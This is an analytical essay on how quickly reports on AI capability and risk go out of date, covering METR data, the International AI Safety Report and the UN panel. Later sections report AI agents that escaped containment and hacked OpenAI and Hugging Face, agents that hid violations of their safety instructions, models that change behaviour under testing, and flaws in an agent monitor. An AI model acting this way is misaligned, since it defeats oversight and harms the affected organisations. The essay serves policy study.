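METR's main tasks are self-contained and can be checked by a computer, so a fourfold longer horizon does not mean that AI is four times as dangerous, or even as useful. Models have done less well on work that calls for judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models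 on its own staff's work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six, including the two that top Epoch's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

The size of the gap is in dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based task lengths with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap to OpenAI's figure widened between June and October. Naam estimated the benchmark-based lengths from index scores instead of using direct METR measurements, and critics objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But if Naam is roughly right, the d that matters for real work is longer than four months, and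 reports on AI go out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

Risk also depends on who can use a system, what they want to do with it, and how well safeguards and defenders hold up. An ability can grow tenfold without raising the risk if an attacker still lacks materials or access, and then a small further gain may remove the last obstacle. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the difference between judging ability and judging risk. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date, which is long enough for about one doubling at the latest rate.

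### Which findings age fastest

Capability figures and the forecasts based on them go out of date first. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Statements about what the best model can do soon go out of date, and claims that it cannot do a task tend to do so even sooner.

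Descriptions of safeguards may go out of date just as quickly, since an attacker can find a weakness one day and the company can fix it the next. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents up to 21 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. A report with a July cut-off would have described a system that had since changed, and one with a later cut-off would have had to rely on OpenAI's unverified statement about the patches.

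Data on actual harm last longer, mainly because new figures arrive slowly. Someone who is harmed has to notice that AI played a part and report it, and then someone else has to count the cases. A figure for one year may remain the best available for most of the next. It can mislead readers because it describes what weaker systems did.

Causal explanations stay accurate much longer than test scores. For example, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, works best where a computer can check the answer. That explains why models have improved faster at coding and mathematics than at choosing a research direction. This explanation would also have been useful a year ago, when all the scores illustrating it were different.

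Institutional arrangements, such as who may inspect a company's models and who may censor the findings, usually change only when someone signs a contract or passes a law. A chapter on them can stay accurate for years and then suddenly go out of date. Writers often know the date of such a change in advance, unlike the date of a jump in capability.

A chapter on causes could therefore still be worth reading after six years, even if the table of test scores in the same report was useless after one. The calculation with L and T applies to each part of a report separately, and rewriting the whole report every four months would waste much of the effort.

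### The costs of updating too often

Frequent updates can present noise as a trend. In February 2026 METR published its first figure for Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported on 25 February that the reaction went "from feverish to panicked". On 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the model's figure is now about 12 hours, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records. An update that closed at the end of February would have given governments the uncorrected figure, whereas the yearly edition would have included the corrected one.

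The confidence intervals roughly indicate how short a useful cycle can be. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate, and even with a doubling every four months, the horizon needs almost ten months to grow that much. Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests, because the models attempt the same tasks and some of the errors cancel out. Still, if an update every four months relied on one or two new models, it would be hard to distinguish faster progress from luck.

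More editions also mean more work for the same few people. IPCC authors each wrote about 320 replies to reviewers, but only once in a cycle of nearly eight years. The evaluators who supply the data are also short of time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model and skips some releases. In the spring of 2026, it listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had no figure for. Unless evaluators produce measurements faster, a more frequent report can only repeat the old ones.

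Frequent updates may also tire readers. An official who receives three updates a year, each reporting that the same number has roughly doubled, could reasonably stop opening them and miss one that reports something unexpected. A short update probably needs to begin with any changes to the conclusions, or state that there are none.

### The evidence dilemma

A faster report gets a finding to ministers sooner, but it doesn't make the finding any stronger. Governments therefore still face the dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence. In the ageing model, if task lengths double every four months, a government that waits a year will face systems that can handle tasks eight times as long.

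The case for waiting is often weak for AI because the extra time won't answer the question. Good studies take months, and by the time they are ready they describe older systems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, randomly assigned participants to speed up the same piece of software with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. This design is stronger than a benchmark because it tests what people achieve with the models. When METR published the study on 30 November, Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2.

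The choice also depends on which mistake is easier to undo. If the danger turns out to be small, a government can repeal a duty to report test results, with little harm to anyone. A mistaken ban on a class of models does more harm, so a ban needs stronger evidence. Some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, cannot be reversed, and it is reasonable to try to prevent them on evidence too weak to justify most regulation.

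The evidence is thin partly because some of the relevant data are private. Cotra and Naam reached nearly opposite conclusions about the pace of AI within about two weeks of each other, and Anthropic already has data that might settle their disagreement. Naam calls it irresponsible of the company to withhold them while announcing that AI may soon double its pace. Anthropic says the details could speed up other developers, which would be a real drawback if true. But a government that could see the data in confidence would have better evidence without waiting for another year of progress.

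## The International AI Safety Report and its shorter updates

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, closely matches the yearly report in the ageing model, which has a two-month lag. It came out on 3 February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025. Its table of example systems includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was 11 weeks old when the report came out. The team can keep to this schedule mainly because no government can block a sentence or delay publication.

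### The chair, the panel and the secretariat

After hosting the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report. The government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules in February 2024. The government says the IPCC and similar bodies inspired these rules, but the division of power is very different from theirs.

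Under these rules the chair decides the report's scope, content and wording, and picks the writers. The chair also appoints established researchers as senior advisers to guide the writers. Each government that took part in the summit nominates someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. The EU and the UN also have seats, and the OECD joined later. Many governments chose academics, but Britain sent its chief scientific adviser, the United States an official from the Department of Commerce, and Japan a researcher from Sony. The UK government says panel members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries.

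If panel members disagree about the text, the chair and the secretariat first look for a consensus. If they don't find one, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can have a dissenting view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

The rules formally covered only the first report. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for the 2026 edition, but say the writing team, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

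Much therefore depends on one person, Bengio, whom one government chose. He has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and readers who find that far-fetched may doubt that the final wording is neutral. The choice of contributors partly offsets this. The senior advisers for 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan, who doesn't. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2026 report, argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread.

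The secretariat is less visible than the chair but has some influence, because it advises on the choice of writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. For the 2026 edition, nine of its members worked at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home.

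### Five publications in 21 months

| Publication | Date | Time since the previous one | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 6.5 months after the Bletchley summit | General-purpose AI, wide range of risks |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 8.5 months | The same, in more depth |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 8.5 months | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
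| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 6 weeks | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 10 weeks | Risks from the most advanced systems |

The interim report was rushed. Its 75 experts had 15 weeks from the publication of the rules to the publication of the report. The chair, Bengio (2024), wrote in a note at the end of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the shortage of time had left "many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". The writers consulted only a few civil society organisations. They took no input from company representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest, although the Japanese panel member worked for a company. After publication, Bengio invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the full report.

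The UK government expected that full report by the end of 2024, but it came out in late January 2025. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) puts the team at 96 experts, and other accounts round the figure to 100. The second edition had more than 100 contributors. Its main text is about 150 pages long, compared with about 85 in the interim report.

All three longer reports came out shortly before an international AI summit: Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026. A summit provides a fixed deadline and an audience of ministers who have a reason to read the report. Timing the reports to summits also means that the diplomatic calendar determines how old the evidence gets before the next long report, regardless of developments in AI.

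### How the team made the 2026 edition in a year

Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, within weeks of the first edition, and lasted until July. A team of just over 30 people then wrote the text. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then combined the drafts and sent them to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies excluded from the interim report could now comment on a text about their own products, though they did not write it.

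This process leaves out most of the steps that take up the IPCC's timetable. No plenary approves an outline, no government nominates authors, and the combined draft goes through one main round of review. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", according to Bengio and colleagues. Readers of the AI report can see who reviewed it but, unlike readers of an IPCC report, they can't see what the reviewers objected to, so they have to trust that the writers dealt with serious criticism.

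The review was also less external than the long list of reviewers suggests. Five of the civil society organisations on the list, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also employed members of the writing team. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the IPCC has had similar problems with specialised topics. Written replies to reviewers would be a useful safeguard, and the team could publish them after the report to avoid delaying it.

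### Why the Key Updates began

By the autumn of 2025, the report's leaders had concluded that a yearly edition was too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published on the day of the first Key Update. When the January edition came out, reasoning models were new and nobody knew how much they would matter. Nine months later, millions of people used them every day. The three also worried that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is improving.

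PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes the new format as "shorter, focused reports on critical developments". Each one covers a single part of the subject. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues wrote the first with a team of 15, about half the size of a full edition's team. The panel of government nominees had the same role as for a full report. It provided "technical feedback only", according to Bengio (2025) in *Second Key Update*. Outside groups also contributed, including four from Australia named by the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *First key update* (2025).

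All 15 writers of the first Key Update also worked on the 2026 edition. They could reuse what they had read and written, so the update took little extra work. This overlap may also explain the update's timing, since the 2026 team was still planning in the first half of the year.

The main weakness of the updates was their timing. After the January edition, readers waited 37 weeks for the first update. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows between 2.3-fold and 4.4-fold in that time. Governments preparing decisions in the summer of 2025 had only the January edition. Two updates and a full report then came out within 16 weeks, which was almost too much to read for a government preparing a decision that winter. If the two updates had been spaced evenly between the editions, they would have come out in early June and early October.

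The Key Updates shortened the wait between publications, but their evidence apparently wasn't much fresher than the full report's. The most recent task-length figure in the article by Bengio and colleagues is from August, so it was about two months old in mid-October. The two updates also covered different subjects, so neither subject was updated more than once that year.

### What a yearly reader would have missed

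The safeguards against biological misuse are the best example of what an update can add. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because the model was more capable in areas relevant to biological and other weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Google DeepMind did the same with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

Someone who relied only on the full editions would have learned none of this between January 2025 and February 2026, when the next edition came out more than eight months after the Anthropic release. The first Key Update cut that delay to less than five months. An attentive official could have known even sooner, because each company announced its own decision when it made it. The update brought those decisions together, showing that three competitors had separately tightened their safeguards within a few months.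 In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues noted that it was still hard to say how far the difficulty of obtaining materials holds back someone who has the knowledge to build a weapon.

Test scores changed even more. In the article that accompanied the first update, Bengio and colleagues gave these figures for the best systems:

| Test | Around the start of 2025 | By the first Key Update |
|---|---|---|
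| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from more than 100 fields | about 5% | about 25% |
| FrontierMath, problems that take experts hours or days | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | about 75% | about 85% |
| Length of software tasks completed half the time | about 40 minutes | more than 2 hours |

The October article and the next edition of the report use different success rates to measure task length. The October figure of two hours is for tasks that AI systems complete half the time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Both measures show roughly a threefold increase, but a reader who compares two hours with half an hour could easily think that performance fell. A series of short reports needs to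 use the same measures throughout so that busy readers don't make this mistake.

By contrast, the full edition was firmer about models that change their behaviour when tested. The October update noted that some models could tell when they were being tested and behaved differently, but that the real-world implications were unclear. Less than four months later, as evidence accumulated, Bengio and colleagues listed this among the main developments of the year and based their warning about pre-release tests on it. Someone who read only the yearly editions would have had no chance to prepare for that conclusion.

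The second Key Update saved its readers less time. It reported that the number of companies with published frameworks for managing serious risks had more than doubled in 2025, and that nobody knew how well the frameworks worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less than a year behind the leading ones. The yearly edition covered the same topics ten weeks later and reported that 12 companies had published or updated a framework. Company policies change slowly, so another update on capabilities would probably have been more urgent.

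The February edition also became outdated quickly. It projected that if the trend continued, by 2030 AI systems could complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. By November 2026 the best models were already finishing week-long tasks in METR's tests, though only about half the time. The edition also found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. By September the UN panel had concluded in its first brief that key risk factors for loss of control were present together.

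### Objections to the tone and scope

The interim report included a dissent from one of the 32 members of its advisory panel, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who thought its tone "excessively negative". The report noted that the future of AI was not predetermined, but Seoighe feared that its language might suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take the report less seriously.

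In his note in the same document, Bengio says that a balanced discussion was especially important to him as chair, and the conclusion states that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a fuller defence. They acknowledged large benefits in healthcare, science and education, and argued that understanding the risks clearly lets institutions respond in proportion to them. This answers part of the objection, because a report about risks will naturally be gloomier than one about AI as a whole. But it does not settle Seoighe's worry about the effect on readers.

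Seoighe also asked for more on education, the information people receive, democratic processes and human rights. The report at first seemed to be moving in that direction, as Bengio promised in May 2024 that the next publication would say more about AI's environmental impact and hoped it would also cover unequal access to AI in more detail. But the 2026 edition dropped the environment and several other topics, though it kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy.

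Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation. They argue that the evidence dilemma is worst where the science is thinnest, so careful analysis is most useful there, and that the UN panel can cover the broader effects. The narrower scope makes sense for a small team with a year to work, but a minister in a country where less than a tenth of the population uses AI may find a report about the most advanced models less relevant. In a foreword to the same edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power. Until the UN panel publishes its first comprehensive report, readers who need the dropped topics have to rely on the 2025 edition or the panel's shorter papers.

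### Which governments stand behind it

Press releases describe the report as "backed by" more than 30 countries and international organisations, but this backing binds governments far less than the IPCC's line-by-line approval does. Governments nominate people who give technical comments, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

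The choice of countries for the report's panel goes back to the guest list for a British summit in 2023. The 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries, or about 15% of the UN's members. Three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three Latin American (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). The panel also included China, India, Saudi Arabia and most of the large European economies, so the report reached more of the world than one limited to Western allies would have. But governments without a seat had no formal way to comment on the draft.

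The United States took part in 2024 and 2025 but is missing from the 2026 panel. Bengio said that it had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. Its reasons are not public, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's questions. The country may have objected to the content, or it may have been pulling back from international cooperation in general, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in the same period.

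Bengio replied that broader agreement would have been better but that the report did not depend on American support. He was right in practical terms, since the report came out on time, many of its writers worked at American universities, and the largest American AI companies reviewed the draft. If the report had followed the IPCC's consensus rule, the American objection could have stopped it. But the report has less influence without American support, because most of the leading AI developers are American and the government best placed to act on the findings has no commitment to them.

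### What the writers could not see

The 2026 edition synthesizes published evidence, but some of the most relevant evidence is private. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have incentives to withhold important information. The writers work from public evidence even though the British institute that helps run the secretariat also tests advanced models.

There is a good argument for this restriction, since readers can look up the sources and no company can influence a conclusion by offering or withholding data on its own terms. The rules already let the writers use sources that no journal has reviewed, if they are of high quality. But the restriction also makes the report's account of safeguards rely heavily on the companies' own descriptions. Reviewers from those companies could correct errors in the draft, but they did not have to reveal problems that the writers had not heard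 about.

More frequent updates would not help with private evidence, but they would shorten long waits like the one in 2025. The first edition was published more than a year after it was commissioned, and the second came out almost exactly a year after the first. If the team keeps to this schedule, a third edition will appear in early 2027, the year the UN panel expects to publish its first comprehensive report.

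## The UN scientific panel's first report and first brief

The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five months after the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel's 40 members wrote the text in about six weeks and used figures that ran up to May, so the latest figures were about a month old at publication, half as old as those in the other report. But the members could not start work until 17 months after the UN's member states had agreed to create the panel.

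### What resolution 79/325 allows

In resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly set out the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the panel and of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, the members must produce one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue. They may also issue thematic briefs when they see a need, update the General Assembly up to twice a year, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The UN does not have to approve their findings.

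The limit of two a year applies only to the updates for the General Assembly. The panel decides how many briefs to issue, and could issue one every month if its members had the time.

The panel also chooses its own working groups. In May 2025, while diplomats were negotiating an early draft of the resolution, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed writing four groups into the text. One of them would have worked on an agreed definition of risk and on possible thresholds for judging AI capabilities. The final resolution names no groups, so the panel can reorganise as the subject changes, but nobody has to set those thresholds, which could have triggered new briefs.

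All of the panel's work must stay outside the military domain, a condition already in the fourth revision of the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (17 July 2025). The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore leaves out autonomous weapons, and chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. The boundary is awkward, because a model that could help a private group make a pathogen could help an army laboratory in the same way.

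At the report's launch, according to a United Nations transcript, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, replied that its role was not to make recommendations, and later said that doing so would make its work "very politicized". The other co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, said the ban on prescribing policy made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

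The members followed this rule less strictly in the report itself. They write that "more sustained processes are needed" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them. Because the panel is itself a UN body, this invites the suspicion of politics that the rule is meant to prevent.

### Seventeen months of preparation, four months of work

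| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in principle to final terms | 22 September 2024 to 26 August 2025 | 11 months |
| Final terms to open call | 26 August to 25 September 2025 | 1 month |
| Open call for candidates | 25 September to 31 October 2025 | 5 weeks |
| Choice and appointment of members | 31 October 2025 to mid-February 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Appointment to first meeting | mid-February to 3 March 2026 | under 3 weeks |
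| First meeting to preliminary report | 3 March to 1 July 2026 | 4 months |

Agreeing on the terms was the longest step and took several months of negotiations in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The open call then drew more than 2,600 applications. The General Assembly had appointed the members by 13 February 2026, when Euronews (2026) reported the vote. Preparation took more than four-fifths of the 21 months between the agreement in principle and the report. The panel first met six months after the resolution and delivered the report only four months later.

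The *International AI Safety Report* got started much faster than the UN panel, about three months after the Bletchley summit. Its interim report then took 15 weeks, and the UN panel's report took 17 weeks from the first meeting, so the two groups worked at about the same speed once they started. In return for the longer wait, the UN panel has a mandate that the whole General Assembly adopted by consensus, and members from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa.

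Most of this won't have to be repeated, since the panel is permanent. But its members serve three-year terms, which end in early 2029. The first selection took more than five months from the open call to the first meeting. If the next one takes as long, the UN will have to open the call by about September 2028 to avoid a gap.

The panel was also under pressure to finish by 6 July, the date of the first Global Dialogue, where the United Nations had announced that it would present its "inaugural annual report". The members met the deadline with a report of about 40 pages, not counting references, and called it preliminary. The IPCC's delegates keep putting off a decision on their timetable, but the UN panel could not move its date, so it reduced the scope of the report.

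### How 40 people wrote a report in six weeks

Between March and July the members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, about one every two days. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, which kept UN managers from influencing the text. Nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN system also supported the work.

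The members describe the content as a "broad consensus" and say that none of them has to endorse every point. This rule saves a lot of time, because one objector among 40 cannot hold up a paragraph, but it also hides useful information. The UN panel's task includes documenting scientific disagreement, yet its disclaimer does not identify the points that divided its members. The first *International AI Safety Report* allowed printed dissents. A short list of disputed findings would have taken the panel little work.

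Ressa described the agreement differently at the launch, calling the content "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that 40 scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. No government had to approve the UN panel's text, yet it apparently came out milder than some members would have written alone. This supports the argument of Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues that part of the caution comes from the scientists.

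The list of 386 references shows how rushed the work was. At least ten publications appear in it more than once, including the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and two entries with different authors and titles give the same web address. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a mistake for "unanimous". These errors don't change any finding, and a copy editor could have fixed them in a few days, but they suggest that several groups wrote separately and nobody had time to check the combined text. The panel describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so it left most of the outside scrutiny until after publication.

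The panel repeatedly refers to the *International AI Safety Report* and takes the idea of the evidence dilemma from it. Bengio also has a leading role in both the panel and the earlier report. A minister who finds the same warning from both should not count it as two independent results.

The report went out of date about as fast as the ageing model predicts. In July the panel expected AI agents to complete tasks of days or weeks "soon", and by November the best models in METR's tests could already complete such tasks about half the time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. If the panel keeps the one-month lag, the evidence in the first report will be about 11 months old by then. Over those 11 months, the length of tasks AI can complete will have grown threefold if it doubles every seven months,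 and almost sevenfold if it doubles every four. However, the lag will probably be longer next time, because a comprehensive report with proper outside consultation needs more than six weeks.

### The evidence gaps the panel admits

The panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". This list is one of the most useful parts of the report because the gaps differ in what is needed to fill them.

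Time alone should reduce some of these disagreements. Researchers have measured how much AI speeds up particular tasks, but they don't know whether those gains add up to faster growth in whole economies. Forecasts differ mainly because forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and what new work it will create. The evidence on jobs is similarly unclear. A few more years of employment and output data would narrow both disagreements, though the AI systems in use will have changed by then.

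Other gaps will remain unless someone starts collecting the data. AI uses growing amounts of energy, water and minerals, but companies have no standard way to measure and report this use over a system's whole life. Data on governance is also lacking. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instruments, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. If governments pass more laws without including a way to measure their effects, the next annual report will have to repeat this finding.

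Biological and chemical misuse is the hardest risk to assess. According to the panel, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs for such misuse, but the size of the risk remains poorly understood. The *International AI Safety Report* had reached much the same conclusion in February. The panel is only allowed to synthesise existing research, so it cannot commission the experiments that would settle the question. Some of those experiments would also be dangerous to run or publish.

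The panel also does not know how millions of individual conversations with AI affect a society over time, since existing studies mostly look at a single point in time. It lacks a full picture of the supply chain, from mining to the disposal of old hardware.

### Reactions to the preliminary report

Several critics responded within weeks. A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence, which gives the panel its value.

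The panel's definition of AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act" also drew criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the wording obscures the people who build these systems more than earlier definitions by the OECD and the European Union did. Salvaggio points out that the panel itself, in the chapter on information and democracy, names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The objection deserves attention because officials copy definitions, and this one could shape a law for a decade, long after governments have forgotten the report's test scores. Outside reviewers would probably have caught this before publication.

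The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the report a "citation collage" that lacked conviction. The duplicated references give some support to the criticism of the citations. The criticism about conviction is a complaint about the panel's mandate, since the General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy. Taking sides against large AI companies, as the foundation seems to want, would have pleased some readers but might have alienated the governments that need the report most.

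### Sixty-seven days from disclosure to brief

The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, shows how quickly an international body can assess a single event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past their restrictions. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those belonging to Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

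Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The panel published its brief on 21 September, 67 days after the first disclosure. The first Key Update took almost five months to cover the first of the new biological safeguards. UNSCEAR, which had to estimate doses first, took three years to assess the Fukushima accident.

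A database can be much faster. The OECD's automated incident monitor had an entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, nine days after the first disclosure. Its short AI-written summary describes an attack lasting from 11 to 13 July. The panel used the additional eight weeks to trace related activity back to May, relate the incident to other research on AI agents, and draw comparisons with how other industries handle failures.

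The panel relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, an investigation by METR and published research, and did not investigate the incident itself. OpenAI had engaged METR and Redwood Research to examine how the models behaved. METR completed its report in August, and the brief could hardly have appeared in September without it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that METR's review was to be brief and limited to specific questions, rather than a full investigation of the root causes. The panel therefore had good evidence about how the agents behaved and much weaker evidence about the decisions inside OpenAI that made the incident possible.

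The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident. The panel's most immediate lesson is that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly violate safety instructions and hide it.

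The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It noted that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it, and that no reliable estimate exists. It also warned that stopping this incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents. This caution is sensible, because a single case can prove that a failure is possible but is very weak evidence of how often it will happen. An estimate produced in two months would have drawn most of the attention and would probably have been wrong.

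The brief lists options for governments drawn from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including reporting incidents and having outsiders scrutinise systems. The panel's strongest argument for doing this internationally is that failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

### Publishing first and editing later

The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. It promised to post later versions at the same web address and list the earlier ones below. The panel can then publish findings without waiting for editing, and readers can compare the versions. Readers are much more likely to miss a correction in a journal than a change made this way.

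However, most people read only the first version. Journalists reported on the brief the day it came out, and few are likely to return for a second version. Critics were still citing version 1 in October. The panel therefore needs to get the main findings right the first time and use later versions for details. The press release also needed another edit, since it repeats word for word a sentence about adapting existing safeguards.

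The first news report lost the distinction between options and recommendations. In *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), reprinted by Global Issues, the UN's own news service wrote that the panel had called for AI safeguards to be adapted. The panel was partly responsible, because one of its members, Qinghua Lu, says in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which most readers would take as a recommendation.

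Even at 67 days, the brief was too late for the first political reactions. Employees of AI companies issued an appeal on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The incident also led to questions from the US Congress and an industry pledge, according to 80,000 Hours. The brief could still inform slower decisions, such as whether to require companies to report incidents. For the first two weeks after an event, officials will have to rely on company statements and incident databases, unless the panel publishes a page or two of established facts in that time.

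### Did the panel blame the model for the company's failure?

The most detailed criticism of the brief came two weeks later. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say the company gave the agents a fixed goal without adequate oversight, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the incident was a familiar failure of secure design, and calling it misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the software.

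Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. Early in the brief, the panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. But it later compares the agents' written reasoning to a pattern from human psychology and suggests that some agents acted willingly for the benefit of others. Tucker and colleagues consider this reasoning merely plausible output, given the training data and the context, and think nobody should read motives into it.

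The panel has a partial answer, since the same explanation attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and the press release puts the neglected security practices first. The danger also does not depend on whether agents have motives. If a certain kind of training repeatedly produces systems that break out of tests, governments need to know about it, whatever words the panel uses.

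The critics have a stronger case when they complain about the brief's balance. They acknowledge that the panel discusses civil liability, but it mostly raises difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm and dealing with losses too large for one firm. They would rather start from liability, because holding a company responsible for a break-in does not require anyone to accept a disputed theory about catastrophe. The available evidence probably contributed to the imbalance, since METR's review covered the models' behaviour and did not try to establish who at OpenAI was responsible for what. A brief written this soon after an event tends to focus on the questions that the first investigators asked. The panel could have stated this limit prominently and returned to the company's conduct in a later version.

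Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel chose this incident over all the others. The resolution leaves the choice to the members, and Bengio, the co-chair, had warned about loss of control long before the incident. The choice would have looked much less like his preference if the panel had published a trigger in advance, such as any incident in which AI agents break into another organisation's systems. A published trigger would also have committed the panel to covering the next such incident, whichever company was involved.

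### The second brief

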